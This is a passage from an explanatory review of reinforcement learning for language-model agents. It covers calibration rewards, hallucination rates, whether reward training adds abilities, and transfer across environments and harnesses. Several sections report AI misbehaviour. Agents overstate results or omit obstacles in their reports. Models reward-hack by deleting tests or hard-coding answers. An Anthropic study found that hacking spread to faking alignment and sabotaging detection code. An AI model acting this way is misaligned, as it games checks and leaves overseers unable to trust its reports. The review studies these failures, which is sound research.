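A model with 63% accuracy would have a calibration error of 0.37 if it gave every answer 100% confidence. The model rewarded only for correct answers seems to have done almost exactly that, on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. Adding the Brier score to the reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. In mathematics, it cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy.

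A model can have low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that stated 62% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA but no help in choosing which answers to check. Its average squared error would be about 0.24, only slightly worse than the trained model's 0.21. Between a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, the trained model gave the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for the model rewarded only for correctness. Damani and colleagues also note that the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers, and that its error on unfamiliar questions was still often high.

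The improvement came mainly from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis.

These were single questions, but the same formula would encourage an agent to find out whether its work is good, even when it can't improve it. Suppose the calendar agent is 70% sure of its patch and has time to run one more test, which would show for certain whether the patch works but leave no time to fix it. If only success counts, running the test doesn't change the expected reward, because the patch works 70% of the time either way. With the Brier score, submitting without the test and stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49. Running the test lets the agent correctly state 100% or 0%, which raises the average to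 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70. Training would still require a reliable grader.

### How often leading models guess

The best public comparison of how models handle gaps in their knowledge is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for declining to answer, so answering raises its expected score only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the first version, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

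The firm also publishes what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a fully correct one. These are the figures for leading models in October and November 2026:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
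| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | About 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The figure for Fable 5.2 is calculated from its other results. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, out of the 21% that it didn't get right.

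Fable 5.2 nevertheless had the highest net score of any model, and GPT-6.2 Astra was second to it in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). So the two most knowledgeable models are among those that guess most when they don't know. But a model can have a higher hallucination rate than another and still give equally reliable answers. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong and declines 8, while another gets 40 right and 6 wrong and declines 54. Their hallucination rates are 60% and 10%, yet 13% of each model's answers are wrong.

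A model can have a low hallucination rate without having much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8%. Judging whether a model can detect the limits of its knowledge requires both its accuracy and its hallucination rate.

The rate can change a lot between models from one company. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The rates don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is worse than GPT-6 Astra, because in October, between the two results, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public and added new ones.

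The companies don't disclose enough about their training to explain why the Gemini models decline so much more often. A reward that penalises wrong answers could cause this, and so could training on examples of models declining to answer. Whether an agent declines or guesses matters most when it could look up the answer. For example, a coding agent that overestimates its knowledge of a function may never open the documentation.

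### Reporting what happened

An agent can judge its work correctly and still report it badly. Chen and colleagues list declaring a half-finished job done as a typical failure of agents on long tasks, and in a study by Epoch AI, models overstated the results of their own research. A test suite checks the files an agent leaves behind, so it doesn't reward an honest final message. If a person or a model also grades the message, the agent may score higher by leaving out what went wrong.

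OpenAI has tested a separate reward for honesty. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" on request after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and explains whether it followed them and where it was unsure. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score has no effect on the reward for the main answer.

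Keeping the rewards separate removes an obvious reason to lie. Suppose the calendar agent gets the tests to pass by deleting the one that fails. If a single reward covered everything, the agent could lose the credit for passing by admitting this. With separate rewards, it keeps that credit and gets more for admitting what it did. The method therefore makes cheating easier to find but doesn't discourage it.

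In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The rarer the misbehaviour, the larger the share of violations this represents. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess more than a fifth of its violations. Training made confessions only modestly more honest, since the model often confessed without it.

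The method also assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to satisfy the grader. This is plausible for blatant violations, where a convincing lie takes work, but less certain for subtle ones that the grader can't detect. And the model can confess only what it has noticed, so if the agent doesn't know that its patch broke the export feature, an honest confession won't mention it.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. An agent might find that a file of test dates is missing, skip the tests that need it, and truthfully report that all the tests it ran passed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such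 as a missing file.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. This suggests that the models often notice the obstacle but don't report it unless told to. That would make the problem easier to fix than a failure to notice, at least for Codex users. Developers who run the same model in another harness may have to write such instructions themselves.

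### Judging without a grader

All the training methods in this section need a way to check the judgement, such as an expert's mark, a known answer or a record of what the agent did. For some work, nobody can check it until much later. A research proposal may take months to carry out, and even then a good idea can fail for unrelated reasons.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement by giving models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time. The researchers estimated that a human would agree with the labels 77% of the time, so the labels leave some room for dispute. With only 92 pairs, a model that chose at random would score between 40% and 60% in about 95% of tests, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance.

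Newer models did no better. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three of them (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it. Small differences between scores on this test mean little, but there is no sign that the rapid progress on gradable tasks has carried over to it. Models also designed evaluations for METR, and these were similarly disappointing.

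Labs could train models on more comparisons made by experts, much as DeepSeek did with proofs. But mathematicians largely agree on whether a proof is valid, and a verifier can identify the faulty line. Experts agree less about which research is worth doing, so a model trained on their choices might learn their shared preferences without getting better at predicting which projects will succeed.

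## Whether reward training adds new abilities or strengthens existing ones

GRPO reinforces a model's own attempts, so the model learns only from successes it has already produced at least once. Some researchers conclude that rewards only make a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. Others argue that many small updates can add up to abilities the model didn't have before. If the first group is right, pre-training largely determines what an agent can do, and more reinforcement learning will mostly make it more consistent.

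### Comparing models over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward training adds new abilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used pass@k, which measures how often a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, with a very large k. If rewards add abilities, a trained model should solve problems that the base model, the version before reinforcement learning, can't solve even in hundreds of attempts.

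Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A in 10% of attempts and B in 2%. After training, the model solves A in 60% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) has risen from 6% to 30%. But in 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

The real results were a milder version of this. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones:

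| GRPO updates | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on new problems, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms also left that share nearly unchanged. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. After training, it solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a sample of about 50 coding problems, another model solved 23 before training and 20 after, including one it had previously missed.

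The fall in pass@256 is small. The lack of any rise is more striking, because the test can detect one, as it did when a model fine-tuned on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k tested. Yue and colleagues also report that the reward-trained model's solutions were already likely to come from the base model, but they checked this on only two problems.

### Lucky guesses

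AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that picked one at random would be right 0.1% of the time, but its chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1024</sup>, or about 64%. So when k is very large, a base model can get credit for lucky guesses on problems it can't solve.

To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems, those a model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved seven of these, five with valid reasoning and one with reasoning that was unclear. The trained model had solved six, four with valid reasoning. The coding results followed the same pattern as the math results, and a guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests. So luck probably doesn't explain the main finding, though it could easily account for a problem or two on a test as small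 as AIME.

In practice, a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the right attempt. A coding agent may have a test suite for that, but there is usually no equivalent test for a travel plan.

### Learning to combine skills

Much of the evidence that reward training adds new abilities comes from tasks that models rarely see in pre-training. In ProRL (2025), a model trained with longer reinforcement learning solved tasks that its base model never solved. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) write in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that ProRL's success came on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models were weak.

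In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment in which they knew exactly what the model had learned before reward training. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of text, for example by removing its vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model until it could apply each function from its name alone. They then trained it on problems that nested two functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and rewarded it only for the right output. The test problems used different functions from those in the reward training, so the model had never practised the combinations it was tested on.

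Another copy of the model learned by imitation. In each of several rounds, it attempted the same two-function problems and then trained on its correct attempts.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitation of its own correct attempts at two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Rewards on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

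Over many attempts, Yuan and colleagues found the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had found. On five-function problems, a model rewarded on one- and two-function problems scored four points higher than the first-stage model with one attempt and about 25 points higher with 1,024. On one- and two-function problems, its lead shrank as the number of attempts grew. Yuan and colleagues therefore suspect that earlier studies found no new abilities because they trained and tested models on problems that the base models could already solve given enough attempts.

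The new skill was fairly narrow, since each problem stated which functions to apply and in what order. But it carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must work out how to combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basics of Countdown went from solving 17% of three-number puzzles to 35% after training with rewards on only the string problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown itself reused familiar sub-calculations in arrangements they hadn't seen in training.

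In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) got a much less encouraging result on another task that requires search. Their models saw grids of numbers before and after a change and had to write a program that made the change, using functions from a set of 119 basic ones. When a model had been fine-tuned only on one-function programs, GRPO never got it to solve a two-function task. When the fine-tuning had included two-function programs, GRPO raised pass@64 by 2.1 points, made no difference at 256 or more attempts, and did not help with longer programs.

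The size of the search may explain much of the disagreement. A model that can carry out two nested functions can carry out three by the same routine if the problem names them. But if the model has to choose the functions itself, there are about 14,000 ordered pairs and 1.7 million triples, including those that don't fit together. Planning a software repair is more like choosing the functions than carrying out named ones.

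The experiments agree that practice on separate skills is a poor way to teach a model to combine them. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains on each skill after reward training, but no reliable gain on problems that needed two skills together. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained models on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second required the answer to the first. An 8-billion-parameter model then averaged 73.7% on chains of three problems, compared with 46.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For agents, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on whole workflows rather than single tool calls, because practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

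### Choosing between known methods

Reward training can improve a model a lot without teaching it a new method. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Working forwards suits puzzles that ask for the result, and working backwards suits those that ask for an unknown starting number. At first, a model that had learned both methods picked one at random. After reward training with GRPO on longer puzzles, it picked the one that suited the puzzle and got at least 95% right. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at about 60% or 50%, and the researchers saw no new methods appear.

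*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes a model that learned new strategies from reward training. The researchers pre-trained it to rewrite strings of symbols using simple rules, then rewarded it only for the right final answer. The model learned to merge several rules into a single step and reused these merged steps across problems. It solved problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, since the model already knew every rule it merged.

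### Tasks just beyond reach

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation that fits most of these results. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

On problems within the pre-training range, GRPO raised pass@1 but not pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, with gains both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. There were no such gains when the training problems were much too hard, because the model had almost no successes to learn from.

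The model also needed to have the basic parts of the skill already. The researchers tested this with problems that had the same underlying mathematics but a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. GRPO could extend the model's ability in the new setting to problems with 20 operations when at least 1% of the pre-training data consisted of simple two-operation examples in that setting, but not when the share was 0.1% or zero. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly found that rewards taught a model to combine memorised facts with facts in the prompt only if it could already use both kinds separately.

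Other stages of training can prepare a model to learn a task from rewards. With the same total computing budget, mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations followed by GRPO beat GRPO alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained with rewards on chains of five string functions never found right answers, even with twice as many attempts. It began to find them after a short round of fine-tuning on combined examples, although only 77% of those examples were correct.

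As a model improves, the problems at the edge of its ability change. Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, therefore generate new problems during training. Their method scores each problem by how much the model could still gain from it:

ρ = 1 − s/n if s ≥ 1, and 0 if s = 0

Here s is the number of successes in n attempts. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts scores 0.875, and a problem that it always or never solves scores zero. The score is highest after a single success, which could be a fluke, so the method averages scores over many problems of the same type. It then favours the types with high averages and makes small changes to their problems, such as adding a die to a probability problem.

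After 500 updates on dice problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for the best competing method. A version that used the same score to choose among a fixed set of problem types reached 31.2%, so the gain depended on the new types. On the hardest dice problems, the full method scored 20.7%, while the standard methods stayed below 5.5%. Gains on three other tasks were about four to six points after 200 updates. These accuracies are for single attempts, so they don't show whether the original model could have solved the hardest problems in hundreds of attempts. The method also requires a program that can generate and check problems, which is much easier to write for dice than for software repairs.

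### Whether the results apply to agents

Most of these models answered in a single turn. Yue and colleagues suggest that training over several turns might produce new abilities, because an agent gets new experience from its environment. For example, an agent that doesn't know how a date library works can open the documentation, while a model without tools can't find out however many attempts it gets. Rewards can teach the agent to open the documentation more often. But an untrained agent could also open it in one of its 256 attempts, so a fair test would give the trained and untrained agents the same environment and the same number of attempts.

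Strengthening an ability is also harder to distinguish from adding one when tasks are long. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the untrained agent gets each one right half the time. If one error ruins the task, the agent succeeds about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 is only about 0.02%. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. By Yue and colleagues' test, training would have added a new ability, although the agent could already do every step.

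Few agent experiments directly test whether reward training adds new abilities or strengthens existing ones. Men and colleagues found that GRPO could raise pass@8, the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts, in their planning worlds, but eight attempts are too few to find the limits of what the original model can solve.

In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) trained agents to carry out simulated science experiments. In some attempts the environment gave hints, at first by suggesting actions and later by reporting the agent's progress. The hints made a weak agent more likely to succeed. In tests without hints, a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 3.9% to 28.9% with ordinary GRPO, and to 34.4% with hints during training. These are the best scores from tests repeated throughout training, so they somewhat overstate performance.

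Even such a large rise could come from strengthening existing abilities alone. If the untrained agent had a 3.9% chance of solving each task, it would solve about 30% of them at least once in nine attempts. If instead it always solved a few tasks and never solved the rest, the trained agent must have learned to do tasks that it couldn't do before. The average success rates are the same in both cases.

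### Proofs of open problems

In 2026, AI systems solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. No proof existed for them to copy, so their training doesn't limit them to repeating known solutions. How much of this ability came from rewards is less clear. Pre-training exposes a model to a great deal of mathematics, and a new proof can be a new combination of known techniques. A system that can check its proofs by computer can also make many attempts and discard the failures, which is much like pass@k with a very large k and a perfect grader.

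Repeated attempts alone are unlikely to produce a long proof, though, for the same reason they rarely get an unreliable agent through a long task. Rewards may have made the individual steps reliable enough for the whole proof to succeed. Researchers could test this by giving the same tools, human guidance and computing budget to a version of the model from before reinforcement learning. If that version consistently failed where the trained model succeeded, the rewards would have extended what the model could prove in practice, even if every technique in the proofs came from pre-training.

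## Whether the trained abilities hold up outside training

The calendar agent may reliably repair the bugs it practiced on and still fail when the job changes. If its skills were robust, it could also fix an unfamiliar program, use a harness whose commands have different names, work for a week instead of an hour, and decide sensibly what to do when the user asks only for "a more reliable calendar". Researchers have tested agents in new environments and harnesses much more than on vague goals. T1's results on longer tasks are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of rewards.

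### Training in one environment and testing in others

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used GRPO to train small Qwen models in one of five environments, then tested them in all five. The environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world).

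Within one environment, training carried over well to harder tasks. After the 7-billion-parameter model practised only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Tasks were classed as hard because the untrained model often failed them, not because they took more steps, so this result doesn't conflict with Men and colleagues' finding that training on short tasks didn't teach models to do long ones.

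Much less carried over to other environments. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Trained in | Score there before training | Score there after training | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.6 | 86.5 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | 31.2 | 46.1 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 33.6 | 80.9 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | 26.6 | 92.0 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | 67.0 | 88.8 | −3.23 |

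On average, training raised scores by about 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in others. The gains in other environments were larger when the two environments required a similar skill. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. But the same training lowered the ALFWorld score from 26.6 to 16.8. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so an agent with the wrong habits gets little help correcting them.

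After training on BabyAI, the 7-billion-parameter agent's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent had come to depend on that list. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. Such large changes in opposite directions also suggest that the average changes are less precise than they look.

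The researchers had another model sort the failures by cause. On WebShop, losing track of the task's state caused 4.3% of failures for agents trained there and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. In every setting, more than a tenth of failures came from agents that trusted an early conclusion without checking it. Training in an environment therefore seems to help an agent keep track of tasks there, but overconfidence remains common even in that environment.

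Training in several environments one after another worked better than the weak transfer might suggest. When the WebShop agent was then trained on TextCraft, it scored 82.5 there, slightly more than an agent trained only on TextCraft, and its WebShop score fell by only 0.2 points. Training on all five environments in turn gave about the same results as training on a mixture of them. This favours labs that can pay for many environments, but it doesn't show that an agent can handle an environment it hasn't trained in.

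Abilities also transfer better from some training environments than from others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) identifies the richness of the information an agent sees and the complexity of the planning as important influences on transfer. Adding a little irrelevant content to the observations during training consistently made agents more robust in other domains, perhaps because they could no longer treat everything they observed as relevant.

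### Reshaping an environment around the agent's weaknesses

A lab can also alter the environments it already has. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) wraps an environment in a software layer that changes how the agent experiences it but keeps the original grader. The layer can hide a mug in a drawer before the task starts, shorten the descriptions the agent reads, or join two tasks into one. For a coding agent, it can reject any patch until the agent has run the tests. A second program, which uses the same model as the agent, reads the agent's attempts, identifies a weakness and writes a change to target it. The program keeps the change only if new attempts show that the task is still solvable and hard enough for the agent to learn from.

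Most of the reported gains came from written advice that the researchers extracted from practice attempts and gave to the agent, without changing the model's weights. On unfamiliar types of ALFWorld task, the agent succeeded 70.4% of the time with advice from the reshaped environments and 61.4% with advice from the original ones. On familiar types, the gain was only 2.9 points.

When the researchers instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO, the pattern reversed. Reshaping the environments raised success on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 81.4% to 87.9%, while success on unfamiliar ones went from 89.6% to 88.8%. A drop that small could easily be chance, and a score near 90% leaves little room to improve. Still, the nine-point gain on unfamiliar tasks is evidence for the advice, not evidence that reward training generalises.

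### Changing the harness

When an agent is trained through a single harness, some of what it learns is specific to that harness. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by varying five parts of a harness: the system prompt, the tools, the form of the observations, the handling of context and the workflow. Three versions of each part give 243 possible harnesses. They trained on 18 of these, chosen so that any two versions of different parts appeared together exactly twice. They tested the models on 18 new combinations and on Claude Code, which they had kept out of training. The table shows average success across three benchmarks of office work and general computer tasks, after training with GRPO.

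| Training | 4B: new combinations | 4B: Claude Code | 30B: new combinations | 30B: Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 24.5% | 30.8% | 32.0% |
| One harness | 31.1% | 28.6% | 39.1% | 35.4% |
| 18 harnesses | 40.9% | 37.2% | 44.4% | 41.2% |

After training in one harness, the smaller model gained nearly 12 points on the new combinations but only about four in Claude Code. The new combinations are the milder test because the agents had met every individual part during training. After training in 18 harnesses, the smaller model gained almost 13 points in Claude Code. On two of the benchmarks, a model trained in one harness did slightly worse in Claude Code than it did without training. The advantage of training in many harnesses was smaller with PPO, at 3.6 points for the smaller model on the new combinations.

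*OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports a similar result for a 30-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a harness called ZeroClaw added 13.5 points in that harness, but only 3.3 and 4.6 points in two harnesses the model hadn't seen. Training in all three added 16.0 points in ZeroClaw and 9.5 and 20.3 points in the other two. The extra variety helped even in ZeroClaw, but this second result doesn't test transfer because no harness was left out of training.

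A larger share of the improvement can carry over to a different harness. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to compete in past machine-learning contests, where agents run many experiments over up to 12 hours. Its medal rate across 22 contests rose from 37.9% to 72.7% in the training harness and from 42.4% to 69.7% in Claude Code, so nearly four-fifths of the gain carried over. The model may have depended less on its training harness because it had first learned from general coding and tool-use examples, or because that harness left most decisions to the model instead of prescribing a search procedure.

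Training in more than one harness can also lower an agent's performance in its usual one. In experiments reported in *Harness-S* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO in its usual harness completed 49.0% of AppWorld tasks there, while a version also trained in Claude Code completed 46.7%. GRPO has no training signal when every attempt at a task fails, and the researchers' own method uses other harnesses only in those cases. The agent retries the task in harnesses that a language model has revised to repair particular faults, and learns from those attempts. The resulting agent outperformed one trained with ordinary GRPO when both used the original harness without revisions, and it kept some of that advantage in harnesses it had never used.

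In the same experiments, choosing a suitable revised harness for each AppWorld task raised success from 31.9% to 45.4% without any training of the model. That is most of the gain that GRPO achieved.

Several labs now train agents across harnesses. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) uses small harnesses built from interchangeable parts, because commercial ones steer the model with many instructions and safeguards. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that adding 1.3 billion tokens of attempts from outside harnesses to supervised fine-tuning improved generalization in the company's internal tests. *ClawGym II* (2026) compares each attempt only with others at the same task in the same harness. If GRPO compared attempts from an easy harness with attempts from a hard one, it would reinforce everything the agent did in the easy one.

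Frontier models also do worse in a poorly matched harness. The official harness for ARC, a test built on unfamiliar puzzles, discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old work raised the model's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. Li and colleagues found that the choice among good coding harnesses made little difference, but their finding evidently doesn't extend to a harness that discards the model's own reasoning.

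### Higher scores without the skill

Reward hacking can raise a score with little or no change in the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose the calendar agent fixes 40 of 100 bugs before training. After training, it fixes 42 and passes the tests on another 20 by deleting the tests that fail. Its score rises from 40% to 62%, but it fixes only two more bugs. Testing the agent on new bugs may not expose this, because the same trick works wherever the agent can edit the tests.

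GRPO reinforces cheating most strongly on hard tasks. If seven honest attempts fail and the eighth passes by cheating, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as an honest repair would have received. The agent may therefore learn to look for loopholes when honest attempts fail.

The simplest way for an agent to cheat is to delete or weaken a test. It can also write code that recognises the dates in the test and returns the expected answers. Barber and Denain's interviewees described models searching online for a published solution, or opening a later version of the project in which the original programmers had already fixed the bug. Finding that later version takes skill with version control, but it doesn't teach the model to repair programs.

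It can be hard to tell whether a model passed a test honestly or by cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass, which makes the pass rate a measure of how often a model cheats. Frontier models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more. These rates don't measure how often a model cheats when an honest solution is available, but they matter for long, difficult work, where an agent will sometimes get stuck.

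Later evidence on the trend is mixed. Barber and Denain reported in early 2026 that models had become better at not reward hacking over the previous year. Then in June, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that its time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored those attempts. OpenAI acknowledges in Sol's system card that the model sometimes cheats, as Buntz (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. Similarly, the title of a write-up on a contest to speed up the training of a small image classifier, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, credits Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with the best result in both the contest and specification gaming.

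### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to hack its training tasks may also start to misbehave elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be exploited. One trick was to end the test program early with a signal that means success.

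At about the point when the model learned to reward hack, it began to do worse on tests of unrelated misbehaviour. It sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims or cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases, though nothing in its training had rewarded sabotage. The researchers attribute this to the model having learned to associate cheating with other forbidden behaviour, so that practising one made the others more likely.

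They tried several remedies:

- Preventing the hacks removed the source of the problem, but this requires finding every loophole.
- Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, while it continued to misbehave in agent tasks.
- Safety training on a wider range of situations worked better.
- Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting cut the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, even though the model still hacked almost every time. The researchers call this inoculation prompting.

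The researchers taught the model about the hacks and chose tasks that allowed them, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. It does show that the effects of a reward can spread far from the training tasks, which makes the weak transfer of useful skills between environments more striking. Inoculation prompting also doesn't solve the first problem, since a model that hacks nearly every task still hasn't learned to do the work. Honesty training can likewise make cheating easier to find without making the agent more capable.

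### Research work at the frontier

Work inside AI companies is a harder test than most benchmarks, because people assign the tasks to get something done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

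The difference is plausible because monitoring a run mostly requires recognising when a measurement goes wrong, while writing serving code means making it both correct and fast on particular hardware. Researchers also choose which jobs to delegate, so the rise from 23% understates the improvement if they gave agents harder jobs as the year went on, and overstates it if they learned which jobs suit agents.

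Even so, 46% is low compared with the benchmark results. METR estimates GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon at about a working week, or 40 hours. On METR's curve, a model with a 40-hour horizon should complete a three-hour task 93% of the time if β is 1, and 79% if β is 0.5. OpenAI's agents may have included weaker models, but part of the gap is probably because their work was less clearly specified and harder to check than benchmark tasks.

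Agents also often need human help to succeed at longer tasks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI found that over six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Counting those as the agents' own successes would more than double their unaided success rate on these tasks.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular work from the authors' own organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they expect of people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65% of the points on a marking scheme. The share of tasks that produced work ready to use could be much lower.

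Agents have done worse at coming up with new research ideas. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced the method. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups, even though they had their own measurements. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully match it. The test covered only one method, and people who tried to invent a rival to it might also fail.

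CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, got a similar result by having researchers grade agents on questions the researchers had studied themselves. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. MINT Research describes the evaluation as a test of companies' claims about self-improving AI.

### Why mathematics and software look so different

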